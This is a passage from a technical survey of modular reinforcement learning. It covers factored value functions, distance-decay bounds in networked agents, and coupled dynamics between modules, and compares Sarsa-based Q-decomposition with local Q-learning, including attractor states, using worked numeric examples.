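| the same ring, Koller and Parr's earlier method | neighbouring pairs | 12% | 9% |

The policies lost less than the errors in the value would suggest, because the best action stays the same as long as the errors don't change how the actions rank. The linear program was much faster, so it could use functions of three neighbouring computers. With these it found better policies than the slower method did with functions of single computers, and still took less time.

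For larger networks, Guestrin and colleagues rely on the Bellman error, the largest change that one Bellman update makes to the approximate value in any state. The loss from the resulting policy is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times this error. In their experiments the error grew very slowly with the size of the network. But at $\gamma=0.95$ the multiplier is 38, so the guarantee can be weak even when the Bellman error is small.

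The same form also works when the transition probabilities are unknown. In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr (2002) learn a sum of local Q-functions from experience. They warn that their version of Q-learning, like most versions with approximate values, is not guaranteed to converge.

### Decay with distance

Another reply is that distant influences arrive late, so discounting makes them small. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) proves this for networks in which each agent's next state depends on its own action, its own state and its neighbours' states. One of the paper's examples is an epidemic, where a person's risk of infection depends on which contacts are infected and on the protective measures taken. Each agent has its own reward, between 0 and $\bar r$, and follows a localised policy, choosing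 its action based only on its own state.

Now compare two situations that are identical within $\kappa$ links of agent $i$ but may differ anywhere beyond. A difference moves at most one link per step, so agent $i$'s expected rewards are the same up to and including step $\kappa$. From step $\kappa+1$ onwards they can differ by at most $\bar r$ per step, and adding up the discounted differences gives

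$$\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big|\ \le\ \gamma^{\kappa+1}\,\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}$$

The fraction on the right is the most that agent $i$ could earn, so a change $k$ links away can alter its value by at most $\gamma^k$ of that maximum. That limit drops below 1% at 44 links if $\gamma=0.9$, and at 459 links if $\gamma=0.99$. In a ring of ten computers, the farthest is nine links away, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the bound alone still allows a change there to alter the value by up to about 39% of the maximum.

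Influence usually fades faster, because random events erase the effects of the starting state. Qu and colleagues show this under a mixing condition. The condition requires that, for any policy and starting state, the distribution of each agent's own state and action is within a constant times $\mu^t$ of its long-run form after $t$ steps, for some $\mu<1$. The effect of a distant change then shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\mu$ per link.

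For example, suppose each computer keeps its status with probability 0.6, copies its upstream neighbour's with probability 0.2, and otherwise takes a status set by a coin toss. Suppose also that two copies of this ring start in different states and use the same random draws. At each step, every computer has a 0.2 chance of a coin toss, which gives it the same status in both copies. The chance that a given computer still differs after $t$ steps is therefore at most $0.8^t$, and $\mu=0.8$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the factor per link is 0.72, so the product over links falls below 1% after 15 links instead of 44. At $\gamma=0.99$ it takes 20 links instead of 459.

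Qu and colleagues leave open how this kind of mixing follows from the local transition probabilities. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) gives a condition on the strength of interactions between agents that guarantees exponential decay even without discounting, and finds such decay in many randomly generated problems. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves the basic bound for agents that also observe their neighbours, and notes that faster decay makes the approach usable when the discount factor is close to 1.

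Mixing is sufficient for faster decay but not necessary. The ring that only copied statuses does not mix, because once its computers are all up or all down, they stay that way forever. Yet in a long ring with $\gamma=0.9$, each extra link multiplies a computer's influence by 0.64.

### The data needed for a given accuracy

Because influence decays with distance, each agent can keep a Q-table for its own neighbourhood and ignore everything more than $\kappa$ links away. If the influence shrinks by a factor $\rho$ per link, the error is at most a constant times $\rho^{\kappa+1}$. Qu and colleagues build a learning algorithm on this approximation and show that it comes close to a stationary point, where small changes to the localised policies bring no further improvement. The policy it reaches need not be the best localised one. At $\kappa=0$, each agent learns by itself.

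A wider neighbourhood reduces the error but needs more data. In a one-way ring where every computer has two states and two actions, a table that reaches back $\kappa$ links has $4^{\kappa+1}$ entries. With $\rho=0.9$, halving the error bound takes between six and seven more links, which makes the table about 9,000 times larger. With $\rho=0.72$, it takes about two more links, which makes the table about 19 times larger. The table grows much faster in a two-dimensional grid, because the number of agents within $\kappa$ links rises with the square of $\kappa$.

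The learner also has to visit all these entries. Qu and colleagues assume that, from any starting point, every combination of states and actions in a neighbourhood has a fixed minimum probability of occurring after a set number of steps. Fifteen computers have about a billion combinations, so this minimum can be at most about one in a billion.

The decay bound also depends on localised policies. When a single administrator watches the whole ring, a failure on the far side can immediately change which computer she reboots, so the failure's effect no longer has to travel link by link.

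## Coupled dynamics that each module's model leaves out

A module that ignores a neighbour treats its data as if they came from a Markov chain over its own states. With enough data, its estimates still converge, but if the neighbour affects it, they converge to an average of the true transition probabilities, weighted by how often the neighbour was in each state during training.

### The averaged model

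As before, let $x$ be the state and action of module A, and $y$ the state and action of module B. Chen and Peng give the transition probabilities that A's module learns under a joint policy $\pi$ as

$$P_A^\pi(x'\mid x)=\sum_{y}\mu^\pi(y\mid x)\sum_{y'}P^\pi(x',y'\mid x,y)$$

The inner sum is the true probability that A moves from $x$ to $x'$ when B is at $y$. The weight $\mu^\pi(y\mid x)$ is the long-run share of time that B spends at $y$ among the steps when A is at $x$. The usual step-by-step learning rule then converges to the solution of

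$$Q_A(x)=r_A(x)+\gamma\sum_{x'}P_A^\pi(x'\mid x)\,Q_A(x')$$

If A's marginal dynamics are closed, the inner sum is the same for every $y$, so the weights make no difference and $Q_A$ is correct. Otherwise, the weights affect the module's model of its own machine.

In the example of the two machines with linked failures, A fails with probability 0.1 per step if B is up and 0.5 if B is down. Suppose now that B's state is drawn independently at every step, with a 90% chance of being up. A's module, which records only A, estimates a failure rate of $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.5=0.14$ and a value of $1/(1-0.9\times0.86)=4.42$. This value is correct on average, but a module that also recorded B would estimate A's value as 4.58 when B is up and 2.99 when B is down.

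Then B's module changes its policy, perhaps to save power, and keeps B up only 20% of the time. A's failure rate rises to $0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.5=0.42$ and its value falls to 2.09, although nothing about machine A has changed. Until A's module gets new data, it still uses its old estimates, a failure rate of 0.14 and a value of 4.42. It would therefore reject an offer of 3 for the machine, which is more than the machine is now worth.

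More data collected under B's old policy would make the estimate of 0.14 more precise but wouldn't correct it for the new policy. Data from the new policy would correct it, but only until B's policy changed again, which may happen constantly if both modules are learning at once.

The weights also depend on A's own action, which can hide the coupling completely. Suppose that during training an operator idled A whenever B was down. Every record of A running comes from a step when B was up, so the module learns a failure rate of 0.1. If the module later takes over and runs A at every step, with B up 90% of the time, A's actual failure rate will be 0.14.

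### Hidden states that persist

If B's state is drawn afresh at every step, A's own process is Markov, because A's past contains no information about B's next state. But a neighbour's state usually persists. Suppose that B stays in the same state for a whole run, and that it is up in 90% of runs. The chance that A fails at the next step is then 14% at the start of a run, 12.3% after A has survived one step, and 10.2% after it has survived five, because A's survival is evidence that B is up. No single failure rate can capture this change, so Chen and Peng describe each agent's local environment as partially observed.

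The module still learns a single failure rate. B is up in 90% of runs, but A lasts ten steps on average if B is up and two if B is down, so B is up in about 98% of the steps when A is running. The module therefore learns a failure rate of 10.9% and a value of 5.05. The true average value at the start of a run is $0.9\times5.26+0.1\times1.82=4.92$. Even with unlimited data, the module's value would be 0.14 too high on average, and more than 3 too high in the runs where B is down.

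### Errors that feed each other

Wrong values are not the only risk, since modules that are each stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose two modules each keep some quantity near a target, such as the power of a radio transmitter, and let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be their distances from the target. Each module trained while the other was exactly on target, and found that its own error falls by 10% per step. In fact, each also picks up 0.2 of the other's error:

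$$e_A'=0.9\,e_A+0.2\,e_B, \qquad e_B'=0.2\,e_A+0.9\,e_B$$

If both errors start at 1, they grow by 10% per step and reach 2.59 after ten steps, while each module's model predicts 0.35. If the penalty is the squared error and $\gamma=0.9$, each module's model predicts a discounted total of 3.69. The true total is infinite, because the discounted penalty grows by a factor of $0.9\times1.1^2=1.089$ at every step.

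A short test could easily miss this. If only A starts with an error of 1, its error falls to 0.84 over three steps, then rises and passes 1 on the seventh step. Equal and opposite errors would shrink by 30% per step.

In this example, errors die out from every starting point only if each module picks up less than 0.1 of the other's error. With more neighbours, their total contribution must stay below 0.1. Five neighbours that each contribute 0.03 make a shared error grow by 5% per step, although each link alone is below the limit.

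### Predicting the incoming influence

One remedy is to extend the module's model with a prediction of how the outside world will affect the module. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) calls this influence-based abstraction and compares it to a waiter who needs to know how long the food will take but not how the cook prepares it.

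The method starts from the links that lead into the module's part of the state from outside. The outside variable or action at the start of such a link is an influence source, $u$. Next, one finds a set $D$ of variables from the module's own past that contains all the module's information about $u$, so that remembering anything else would not improve the prediction. From the full model and the other agents' policies, one computes $I(u\mid D)$, the probability of each value of the source given $D$. The module then plans with

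$$P(s_A'\mid s_A,a_A,D)=\sum_u P(s_A'\mid s_A,a_A,u)\,I(u\mid D)$$

This is again a weighted average over the outside world, but the weights now change with the evidence. When B keeps one state for a whole run, for example, $D$ is just the number $k$ of steps that A has survived, and

$$I(\text{B up}\mid k)=\frac{0.9\times0.9^k}{0.9\times0.9^k+0.1\times0.5^k}$$

This gives the failure rates of 14%, 12.3% and so on, and the correct starting value of 4.92. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that, in general, if the other agents' policies are fixed, a module that plans with its augmented model finds a policy exactly as good as one computed from the full model.

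How much a module has to remember depends on the problem. In one example, a satellite can compute a route for a Mars rover, and the rover needs to remember only whether and when the route arrived. In another, two robots search a house for an object. To predict where the first robot is, the second may need the history of its own position, the object's position, and whether either robot has found the object. In the worst case, $D$ is the module's entire history, and the augmented model can become very large.

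If one source affects several of the module's variables, the module also has to predict them jointly. Suppose A's module covers two machines that both depend on B, and B is up 90% of the time. In each step, each machine independently survives with probability 0.9 if B is up and 0.5 if B is down, which gives 0.86 overall. Both survive with probability $0.9\times0.81+0.1\times0.25=0.754$, but predicting each machine separately would give $0.86^2=0.740$.

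Computing $I(u\mid D)$ is itself a hard inference problem in general, and Oliehoek and colleagues write that the method is "not providing a free lunch". It helps most when the influence is easy to compute, or when the module has to replan often against the same outside world. It also assumes a known model. (For predictors that are only approximately right, *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) gives bounds on the loss.)

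The policies must be fixed, but a policy here can be any rule that maps an agent's history to actions, including a learning algorithm such as Q-learning. The module then has to predict what that learner will have experienced. If B's rule changes, the influence has to be recomputed, which is easy in the example where B's draws are fresh at every step. A module that has the two failure rates, 0.1 and 0.5, can replace the old 90% with 20% and get 0.42 without new data about A.

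A perfect prediction of B also does nothing to make A's module care about B's earnings, as in the earlier example of the fan.

### Learning where coordination is needed

In many problems, neighbouring modules interact only occasionally, as when two robots share a doorway. Melo and Veloso (2011), in *Decentralized MDPs with sparse interactions*, point out that coordination is then much simpler if one knows which parts of the state space require it. Otherwise, the modules have to learn where to coordinate, a problem Melo and Veloso studied in 2009.

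One way to handle coupled dynamics is to give each module an extra action that looks up the other's state before it acts, with a small penalty for each lookup. The module can then learn the value of looking as it does for any other action.

Suppose that machine A may idle for a step, earning nothing and running no risk, and that B's state is again a fresh draw with a 90% chance of being up. Without looking, the best A can do is run at every step, for a value of 4.42. If it looks first, it can idle whenever B is down, and its value $v$ satisfies

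$$v=0.9\,(1+0.9\times0.9\,v)+0.1\,(0.9\,v), \qquad v=4.97$$

So looking at every step is worthwhile if the penalty for looking is less than about 0.10 per step. If A sometimes didn't need B's cooling, the module would learn not to look at those times, because looking wouldn't change its action.

This can save anything only if interactions are rare and the module can observe the other's state when they occur. The module must also check early enough, because a robot that checks for others only at the doorway may find that it should have taken another route several steps earlier. The value of checking then has to spread back through the states that lead to the doorway, and the module can learn that value only by checking many times in states where doing so seems to have no benefit.

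### Contracts between modules

Engineers who verify hardware and software have long used assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component guarantees its own behaviour on the assumption that its neighbours keep their guarantees. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to modules. A's module learns a policy for the worst behaviour that B's guarantee allows, instead of averaging over what B did in the past.

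Such reasoning can become circular. Suppose each traffic light is guaranteed to prevent congestion at its junction if the neighbouring lights prevent it at theirs. All these guarantees hold even if every junction is congested. Kazemi and colleagues avoid this by induction over time. All junctions start uncongested, and if a junction and its neighbours are uncongested now, its controller keeps it uncongested for the next step. Therefore, no junction ever becomes congested.

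They write each contract as a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few modes as it reads labels such as "congested" and accepts once the module has done what it promised. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the modes of the two modules' automata. Module 1 plays a game against an imaginary opponent. The opponent chooses a label for module 2 that its contract allows, module 1 chooses an action, and the opponent then chooses the worst state $s_2$ that fits the label $\ell$. With $v_1^n$ for module 1's chance of success within $n$ steps,

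$$v_1^{n+1}(s_1,q_1,q_2)=\min_{\ell}\,\max_{a_1}\,\min_{s_2\in\ell}\,\sum_{s_1'}P_1(s_1'\mid s_1,a_1,s_2)\,v_1^{n}(s_1',q_1',q_2')$$

Module 2 plays the corresponding game. If both modules use the policies they found, both contracts succeed with probability at least $v_1\times v_2$.

The proof goes one step at a time. Given the current states and actions, the modules' next states are independent, so the joint expectation of a product is the product of two expectations. Replacing each expectation by its worst case can only lower the result. The bound therefore relies on independent chance events, although each module's state can affect the other's probabilities. If two machines each survived a step with probability 0.9 but never failed together, both would survive with probability 0.8, which is less than the $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ that independence would give.

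In the two-machine example, the contract makes the bound much tighter. Suppose B's contract is to stay up for five steps with probability 0.95. A's module can then assume a failure rate of 0.1 per step, so both machines survive five steps with probability at least $0.9^5\times0.95=0.56$, and this bound is exact. Without the contract, A's module would have to allow for any state of B and assume a failure rate of 0.5. The bound would then be $0.5^5\times0.95=0.03$, although the true probability would still be 0.56.

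Kazemi and colleagues therefore assume that each module sees its neighbours' labels at every step. They also assume that the contracts can be met with positive probability, and that any rough model of a neighbour includes everything the neighbour might do. The result is about the probability of meeting a specification, so it does not directly bound a sum of rewards.

The experiments use minimax-Q learning, a version of Q-learning for games against an opponent. In the simplest, two agents on a 4-by-3 grid have to swap places without colliding. In another, nine traffic lights have to keep at most 20 cars waiting at each junction for 100 steps. The only information each light gets about a neighbouring queue is whether it is below 10 cars, between 10 and 20, or above 20. Learning took 10 minutes on a laptop for the grid and 100 minutes for the lights. Because the components are identical, they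 could all use one learned policy.

The third experiment has sixteen rooms in a circle. Every room must stay between 17 and 23 degrees for 40 steps and be between 21 and 22 degrees at some point. The coupling is very strong. According to the paper's equation, if a room's heater runs at a fraction $u$ of full power, the next temperature is

$$T'=(0.055-0.09u)\,T+0.45\,(T_{\text{left}}+T_{\text{right}})-0.045+4.5u$$

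so a room's own temperature hardly affects what it will be one step later. A module that ignored its neighbours would have almost nothing to go on. Kazemi and colleagues trained one policy on three rooms, on the assumption that the neighbours kept the same contract, and tested it in 1,000 simulations.

This is a good illustration of the induction but a weak test of the learning method, because fixing every heater at 40% power also solves the problem. The equation then becomes $T'=0.019\,T+0.45\,(T_{\text{left}}+T_{\text{right}})+1.755$. If a room and its neighbours are all between 17 and 23 degrees, the room will be between 17.4 and 22.9 degrees at the next step, so no room ever leaves the range. All temperatures approach 21.7 degrees, and from any permitted start they are between 21 and 22 after 24 steps.

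The room and traffic experiments use neural networks instead of a Q-table. The convergence theorem that Kazemi and colleagues cite requires the learner to visit every state and action infinitely often, which is realistic only for small tables. The lower bound holds for the exact solution of each game, so the evidence for these learned policies comes from the simulations.

### Errors passed along a series of modules

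If a module's model is only slightly wrong, one would like to know how far the error spreads. Zhang proves a bound for modules that feed into one another. In the simplest case two modules act in turn, the second starting from the state that the first leaves behind. If $V$ is the value of the state after both have acted, the value before is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2V(s_2)\big]$$

An error in the second module's reward therefore counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the same error in the first. (This applies only if the modules act at successive time steps. Two subroutines within one step count as a single module.)

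In the general bound, replacing a module by one whose one-step output differs by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the value of the whole by at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\kappa}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the largest factor by which the surrounding modules can amplify the error in one pass around the loop, and $\kappa$ is the factor by which one pass shrinks differences between value functions. For two modules in a loop with $\gamma=0.9$, $\kappa$ is 0.81. An error of 0.1 in the first module then changes the value by at most $0.1/0.19=0.53$, and the same error in the second changes it by at most $0.09/0.19=0.47$. If ten modules in a loop each had an error of 0.1, the bounds would add up to 1, the same as the bound for an undivided model with that error.

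The bound requires $\kappa<1$. When rewards are bounded, discounting guarantees this for a simple series, but not when modules also use each other's value estimates within a step. For example, if each update kept 0.9 of a module's own error and added 0.2 of the other module's, the estimates would diverge as the transmitters' errors did.

Even when the condition holds, leaving out a strong influence makes $\varepsilon$ too large for the bound to be useful. Zhang gives a version for models that drop part of the state. If the reward is unaffected and $d$ is the largest total difference between the true and assumed probabilities of the next state, the error in the value is at most

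$$\frac{\gamma\,V_{\max}\,d}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. A's module assumes a failure rate of 0.14, but the true rate is 0.5 when B is down. The probabilities of failing and surviving are each off by 0.36, so $d=0.72$. With $V_{\max}=10$, the bound is 64.8, which is useless for a machine that can't be worth more than 10. The worst actual error is 2.6, if B stays down forever. To guarantee an error of at most 1, the assumed failure rate would have to be within 0.006 of the truth whatever B was doing.

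Zhang's theorem about replacing a module also assumes that the other modules stay fixed. If they are still learning, they may change in response to the new module, and those changes add to the error.

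## Several modules choosing one action

In the machine examples, each module controlled its own part of the action, but the bunny's food and wolf modules have to share every move. This breaks premise 3 of the separation argument (freely combined actions). The arbitrator has to pick one action based on the modules' conflicting reports, and how well it picks depends largely on what each report assumes about later actions.

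### Q-decomposition step by step

Russell and Zimdars' method repeats the same cycle at every time step:

1. In state $s$, each module $i$ reports $Q_i(s,a)$, its estimate of its own discounted reward, for every action $a$.
2. The arbitrator adds up the reports for each action and executes the action with the largest sum, apart from occasional random actions for exploration.
3. Each module receives its own reward $r_i$ and observes the next state $s'$.
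4. The arbitrator chooses the next action $a'$ in the same way, and each module adjusts its estimate for $s$ and $a$.

Having each module report a value for every action is better than having it recommend only one action. Suppose one module's values for left, middle and right are 1, 0.9 and 0, and another's are 0, 0.9 and 1. The first would recommend left and the second right, but middle has the largest sum, 1.8.

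The adjustment in the last step uses a rule called Sarsa, named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action that go into it. With a learning rate $\alpha$, it reads

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\big[r_i+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')-Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

Now add up these updates over all modules, writing $Q$ for the sum of the $Q_i$ and $r$ for the total reward:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

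This amounts to running Sarsa on the undivided problem. If all modules start from zero and use the same $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, then after every step the sum of their tables equals the table that one learner with the total reward would have built. The divided agent therefore makes the same choices and reaches the same globally optimal policy. As with ordinary Sarsa, the agent has to keep trying every action in every state while the learning rate and the random exploration gradually shrink.

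### Which variables a module can drop

For any fixed policy, Q-values add whenever rewards add, whatever the dynamics, as long as each module sees the whole state. If a module sees only some of the state variables, those variables must be enough to predict both the module's next state and the arbitrator's next action. The bunny's food module may meet the first condition, because the wolf doesn't affect where a given move takes the bunny or where the food is. It fails the second, because a nearby wolf changes which way the bunny goes next. How much of the state each module can ignore therefore depends on both the dynamics and the arbitrator's policy.

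*Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes an algorithm of this kind. Each reward component depends on a single component of the state, but each Q-function takes the full state as input and evaluates the policy that results from the summed Q-values.

### Why local Q-learning goes wrong

Q-learning differs from Sarsa in one term. In place of $Q_i(s',a')$, the value of the action that the arbitrator will actually take, a module that runs Q-learning by itself uses $\max_b Q_i(s',b)$, the value of the action that would suit this module best. Adding up over modules, the estimate of future reward becomes

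$$\gamma\sum_i\max_b Q_i(s',b)\ \ge\ \gamma\max_b\sum_i Q_i(s',b)$$

The right-hand side is what an undivided Q-learner would use. The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every module, so local Q-learning overestimates the value of states where the modules disagree. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this error the "illusion of control", Russell and Zimdars' term, because each module's values are correct only if that module controls all later actions.

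The trouble comes from how the next action is chosen in each update, not from Q-learning itself. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) trains a separate neural network for each part of a robot's reward, so that people can see which part favoured an action. It uses Q-learning, but every network's update uses the next action with the highest summed value. The sum of the networks' values therefore behaves like a single Q-learner trained on the total reward.

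Local Q-learning also makes the agent's behaviour depend on how the designer splits the reward. When scopes overlap, the same total reward can be split in many ways. Sarsa leads to the same sum of the modules' Q-values for every split, but local Q-learning can give different sums because the policy that is best for each module's own reward depends on the split.

### Three arms

An agent stands at the centre of a junction with three arms, where it can enter an arm or wait. The end of each arm is one step away and holds a reward of 1, which the agent can collect once. From the end of an arm, the agent can only return to the centre. There is one module per reward, and $\gamma=0.9$.

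If the agent waits, each module could still get its reward on the next step, so waiting has a value of 0.9 for each module. If the agent instead goes to arm 1, that arm's module gets its reward immediately, but the others need a step back and another step out, so the move has a value of $0.9^2=0.81$ for them. With Sarsa, the modules' values reflect the route the arbitrator will take, which here is arm 1, then 2, then 3.

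| Action at the centre | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait (local Q-learning) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| go to arm 1 (local Q-learning) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.62 |
| wait one step (Sarsa) | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 2.22 |
| go to arm 1 (Sarsa) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 2.47 |

With local Q-learning, waiting has the larger sum. The agent waits, is still in the same position with the same values, and waits again. It never collects anything, although it could have had 2.47. More training would not help, because the local values have already converged. Each value is correct by itself, since the agent could reach any one of the three rewards on the next step.

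The agent waits whenever $3\gamma>1+2\gamma^2$, which rearranges to $(2\gamma-1)(\gamma-1)<0$ and so holds for every discount factor between 0.5 and 1. With $n$ arms, the lower limit becomes $1/(n-1)$. The agent therefore never gets stuck with two arms, but with eleven it gets stuck at any discount factor above 0.1.

The example also shows why the Sarsa modules need more than their own part of the state. Suppose the reward in arm 2 is missing in half the runs, and the agent always takes the remaining rewards in order. When the agent goes to arm 1, the reward in arm 3 is worth 0.66 if arm 2 has its reward and 0.81 if not. If the module for arm 3 records only the agent's position and the module's own reward, it learns the average, 0.73, which is wrong in every run.

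### Attractors

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version of this problem on a grid, with fruit on three sides of the agent and a wall on the fourth. The agent has no action for waiting, but it can stay in place by walking into the wall, and it does so forever for any discount factor above 0.5.

They call such a state an attractor. With equal weights on the modules, a state $x$ is an attractor if

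$$\max_a\sum_j Q_j(x_j,a)\ <\ \gamma\sum_j\max_a Q_j(x_j,a)$$

where $x_j$ is module $j$'s part of the state and the $Q_j$ are the values from local Q-learning. The left side is the summed value of the best available action. The right side is the summed value of losing one step and then letting every module have its way.

Laroche and colleagues point out that an attractor can occur without a tie, unlike the dilemma of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good meals. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 3 or a reward of 1, and taking either ends the run. At $\gamma=0.9$, waiting has a summed value of $0.9\times(3+1)=3.6$, which is higher than the 3 from taking the larger reward. Random tie-breaking therefore doesn't help. The agent can also wander forever among several states with this property instead of standing still.

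Attractors can't occur if, for every module, no action is worse than losing a step. Laroche and colleagues give the example of scheduling, where each module is responsible for one job and working on another job only delays its own. Navigation usually fails this condition, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. For navigation, they prove that attractors can't occur if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and $\gamma\le 1/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of actions. With four directions, the guarantee requires a discount factor of at most 1/3, which reduces a reward ten steps away to about 0.00002 of its value. An agent that avoids attractors keeps making progress but may still take a poor route.

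The same overestimate can also make an agent do too much. Russell and Zimdars tested their method on racing and fishery management. In the fishery, a commissioner decides how much each boat may catch. If a boat's module calculates values as if it will set everyone's quotas from next season on, those values can reflect a future in which the other boats catch nothing, so a large catch now seems to reduce the boat's later catches only slightly.

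*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar fishery with ten boats, each allowed to take 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the fish in its region. After each season the remaining fish reproduce and spread over all regions. The stock collapsed when every boat took half or all of its fish. Over up to 100 seasons, a fixed quota of 30% scored 12.47, and summing local values from a one-boat version of the problem scored 12.62. Ten networks that saw the whole state and trained on the total reward reached 13.7, and a learned correction to the local values reached 13.9. The better networks differed in both what they observed and which reward they learned from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using Sarsa instead of local Q-learning. It does suggest that local values alone gained very little over the fixed quota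 here.

### Three assumptions about later actions

Laroche and colleagues sort the methods by which policy each module evaluates. In egocentric planning, each module evaluates its own best policy, as local Q-learning does. In agnostic planning, it evaluates a policy that picks every action at random. In empathic planning, it evaluates the arbitrator's policy, as Russell and Zimdars' Sarsa modules do.

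Agnostic planning has no attractors, because all modules average over the same random actions and the sum of their averages equals the average of the sum. At the three-arm junction, with the four actions equally likely, it gives 1.82 for waiting and 2.09 for moving, so the agent moves. The modules don't need to predict the arbitrator to compute these values, which are exact for the random policy even if each module keeps only its own part of the state, provided that the module's dynamics are closed.

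The drawback is that the agent then acts on values for a policy it doesn't follow. Suppose a reward of 1 lies across a bridge. Once on the bridge, the agent can step forward to collect the reward or step off either side for a penalty of 10, and any of these steps ends the run. A random step is worth $(1-10-10)/3=-6.33$ on average, so under a random policy, stepping onto the bridge has a value of −5.7 at $\gamma=0.9$. The agent therefore stays off the bridge, although walking straight across would have a value of 0.9.

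Empathic planning is the only one of the three with a guarantee of global optimality. Laroche and colleagues prove it for modules that receive the full state, by adding up the modules' Bellman equations. The guarantee applies to the sum of the modules' values, not to each value separately. At the junction, any order of the arms is equally good, so the value for arm 1's module could converge to 1.00, 0.81 or 0.66 depending on how the arbitrator breaks ties, but the total is always 2.47. If the modules receive less than the full state, each has to estimate the arbitrator's choice from its own variables, and even convergence is no longer certain.

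Laroche and colleagues compared the methods in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, 75 of which each have a 50% chance of starting with a fruit, and two ghosts move at random. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching a ghost gives −10. The game has about $10^{28}$ joint states, but each fruit's module takes as input only the player's position and whether its own fruit is still there.

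| Planning method | Discount factor | Result in Pac-Boy |
|---|---|---|
| egocentric | 0.9 | goes to the centre and stays there until a ghost comes near |
| egocentric | 0.4 | near-optimal, slightly faster to train than empathic |
| agnostic | 0.9 | keeps too far from the ghosts and rarely finishes the fruit |
| empathic | 0.9 | near-optimal after 10 rounds of training |

The egocentric agent did well with a discount factor of 0.4 partly because heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. But such a low discount factor makes distant rewards tiny, so a little noise can hide them. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, empathic planning outperformed egocentric planning even when the empathic agent's noise had 100 times the variance. The empathic modules had only local states in this experiment, so their success is evidence that the method can work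 outside the conditions its guarantee requires, at least in one small game.

Agnostic planning had already succeeded on a larger scale in the Hybrid Reward Architecture (van Seijen et al., 2017), which divided the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man into hundreds of subtasks and trained them in parallel. Laroche and colleagues report that it beat the game, one of the hardest on the Atari, after giving up both the requirement that modules see the full state and the guarantee of optimality. It too was overly cautious near ghosts, so van Seijen and colleagues rescaled the values according to how many fruits were left.

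### Reports with no common scale

Everything so far assumes that there is a total reward, equal to the sum of the modules' rewards. Sometimes no such total exists, for instance because different programmers wrote the modules. Suppose a robot's cleaning module assigns a value of 1 to going left and 0 to going right, and its battery module assigns 0 and 2. The sum is higher for right. If the cleaning programmer had counted crumbs instead of rooms, with 100 crumbs to a room, the sum would be higher for left. Changing the unit changes the total, whereas splitting a known total differently only moves reward between modules. Which unit is right can't be determined from the modules' data.

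In 2006, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas used social choice theory, the study of how to combine several people's preferences, to argue that no arbitrator can meet a set of reasonable requirements when the modules' values are not comparable. For example, an arbitrator that ignores units can't distinguish a case where going right would save the battery from one where it would barely affect it. Somebody has to state the trade-off between the goals explicitly. One way is to rank the goals in strict priority. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition* transforms the subtasks before adding them so that the sum respects this ranking.

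Even with a common unit, adding the modules' values can be wrong if they count the same reward more than once. Bouton and colleagues also simulated a car that has to pass a crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians. The car earns 1 for getting past and −1 for hitting someone, and each module evaluates its actions as if only one pedestrian were there. Every module's value therefore includes the full reward for getting past, which the car can earn only once.

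Suppose nine modules output 0.95 for accelerating and 0.85 for braking, while the tenth, which tracks a pedestrian about to step out, outputs 0.1 and 0.8. The values add up to 8.65 for accelerating and 8.45 for braking, so the car accelerates. An arbitrator that uses only the lowest value for each action would compare 0.1 with 0.8 and brake. Bouton and colleagues describe this rule as more risk-averse than adding, but it understates the total risk when many small risks coincide. Ten independent 5% risks make a 40% chance of hitting somebody, but the lowest value reflects only 5%.

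### Evidence for dividing anyway

Only modules with the full state are sure to reach the optimum, but using modules may still help because the separate values may be easier to learn. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on the correct values for a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits, using only 1,000 examples. In theory, acting on the egocentric values is clearly worse than acting on the true optimal values. After such limited training, however, acting on the egocentric values worked better, because the networks had learned them more accurately. The networks learned fastest when they had to output a separate value for each fruit.

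*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) reports further advantages of modularity. The agent moves around a grid with four resources and has to keep four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, near a target of 5. Each level falls by 0.004 per step and rises when the agent is near the matching resource. One version uses a single Q-network. The other uses four smaller networks, one per level, with the same total number of parameters, and chooses the action with the largest summed Q-value. Each of the four receives the same full input as the single network, so any advantage does not come from dropping variables.

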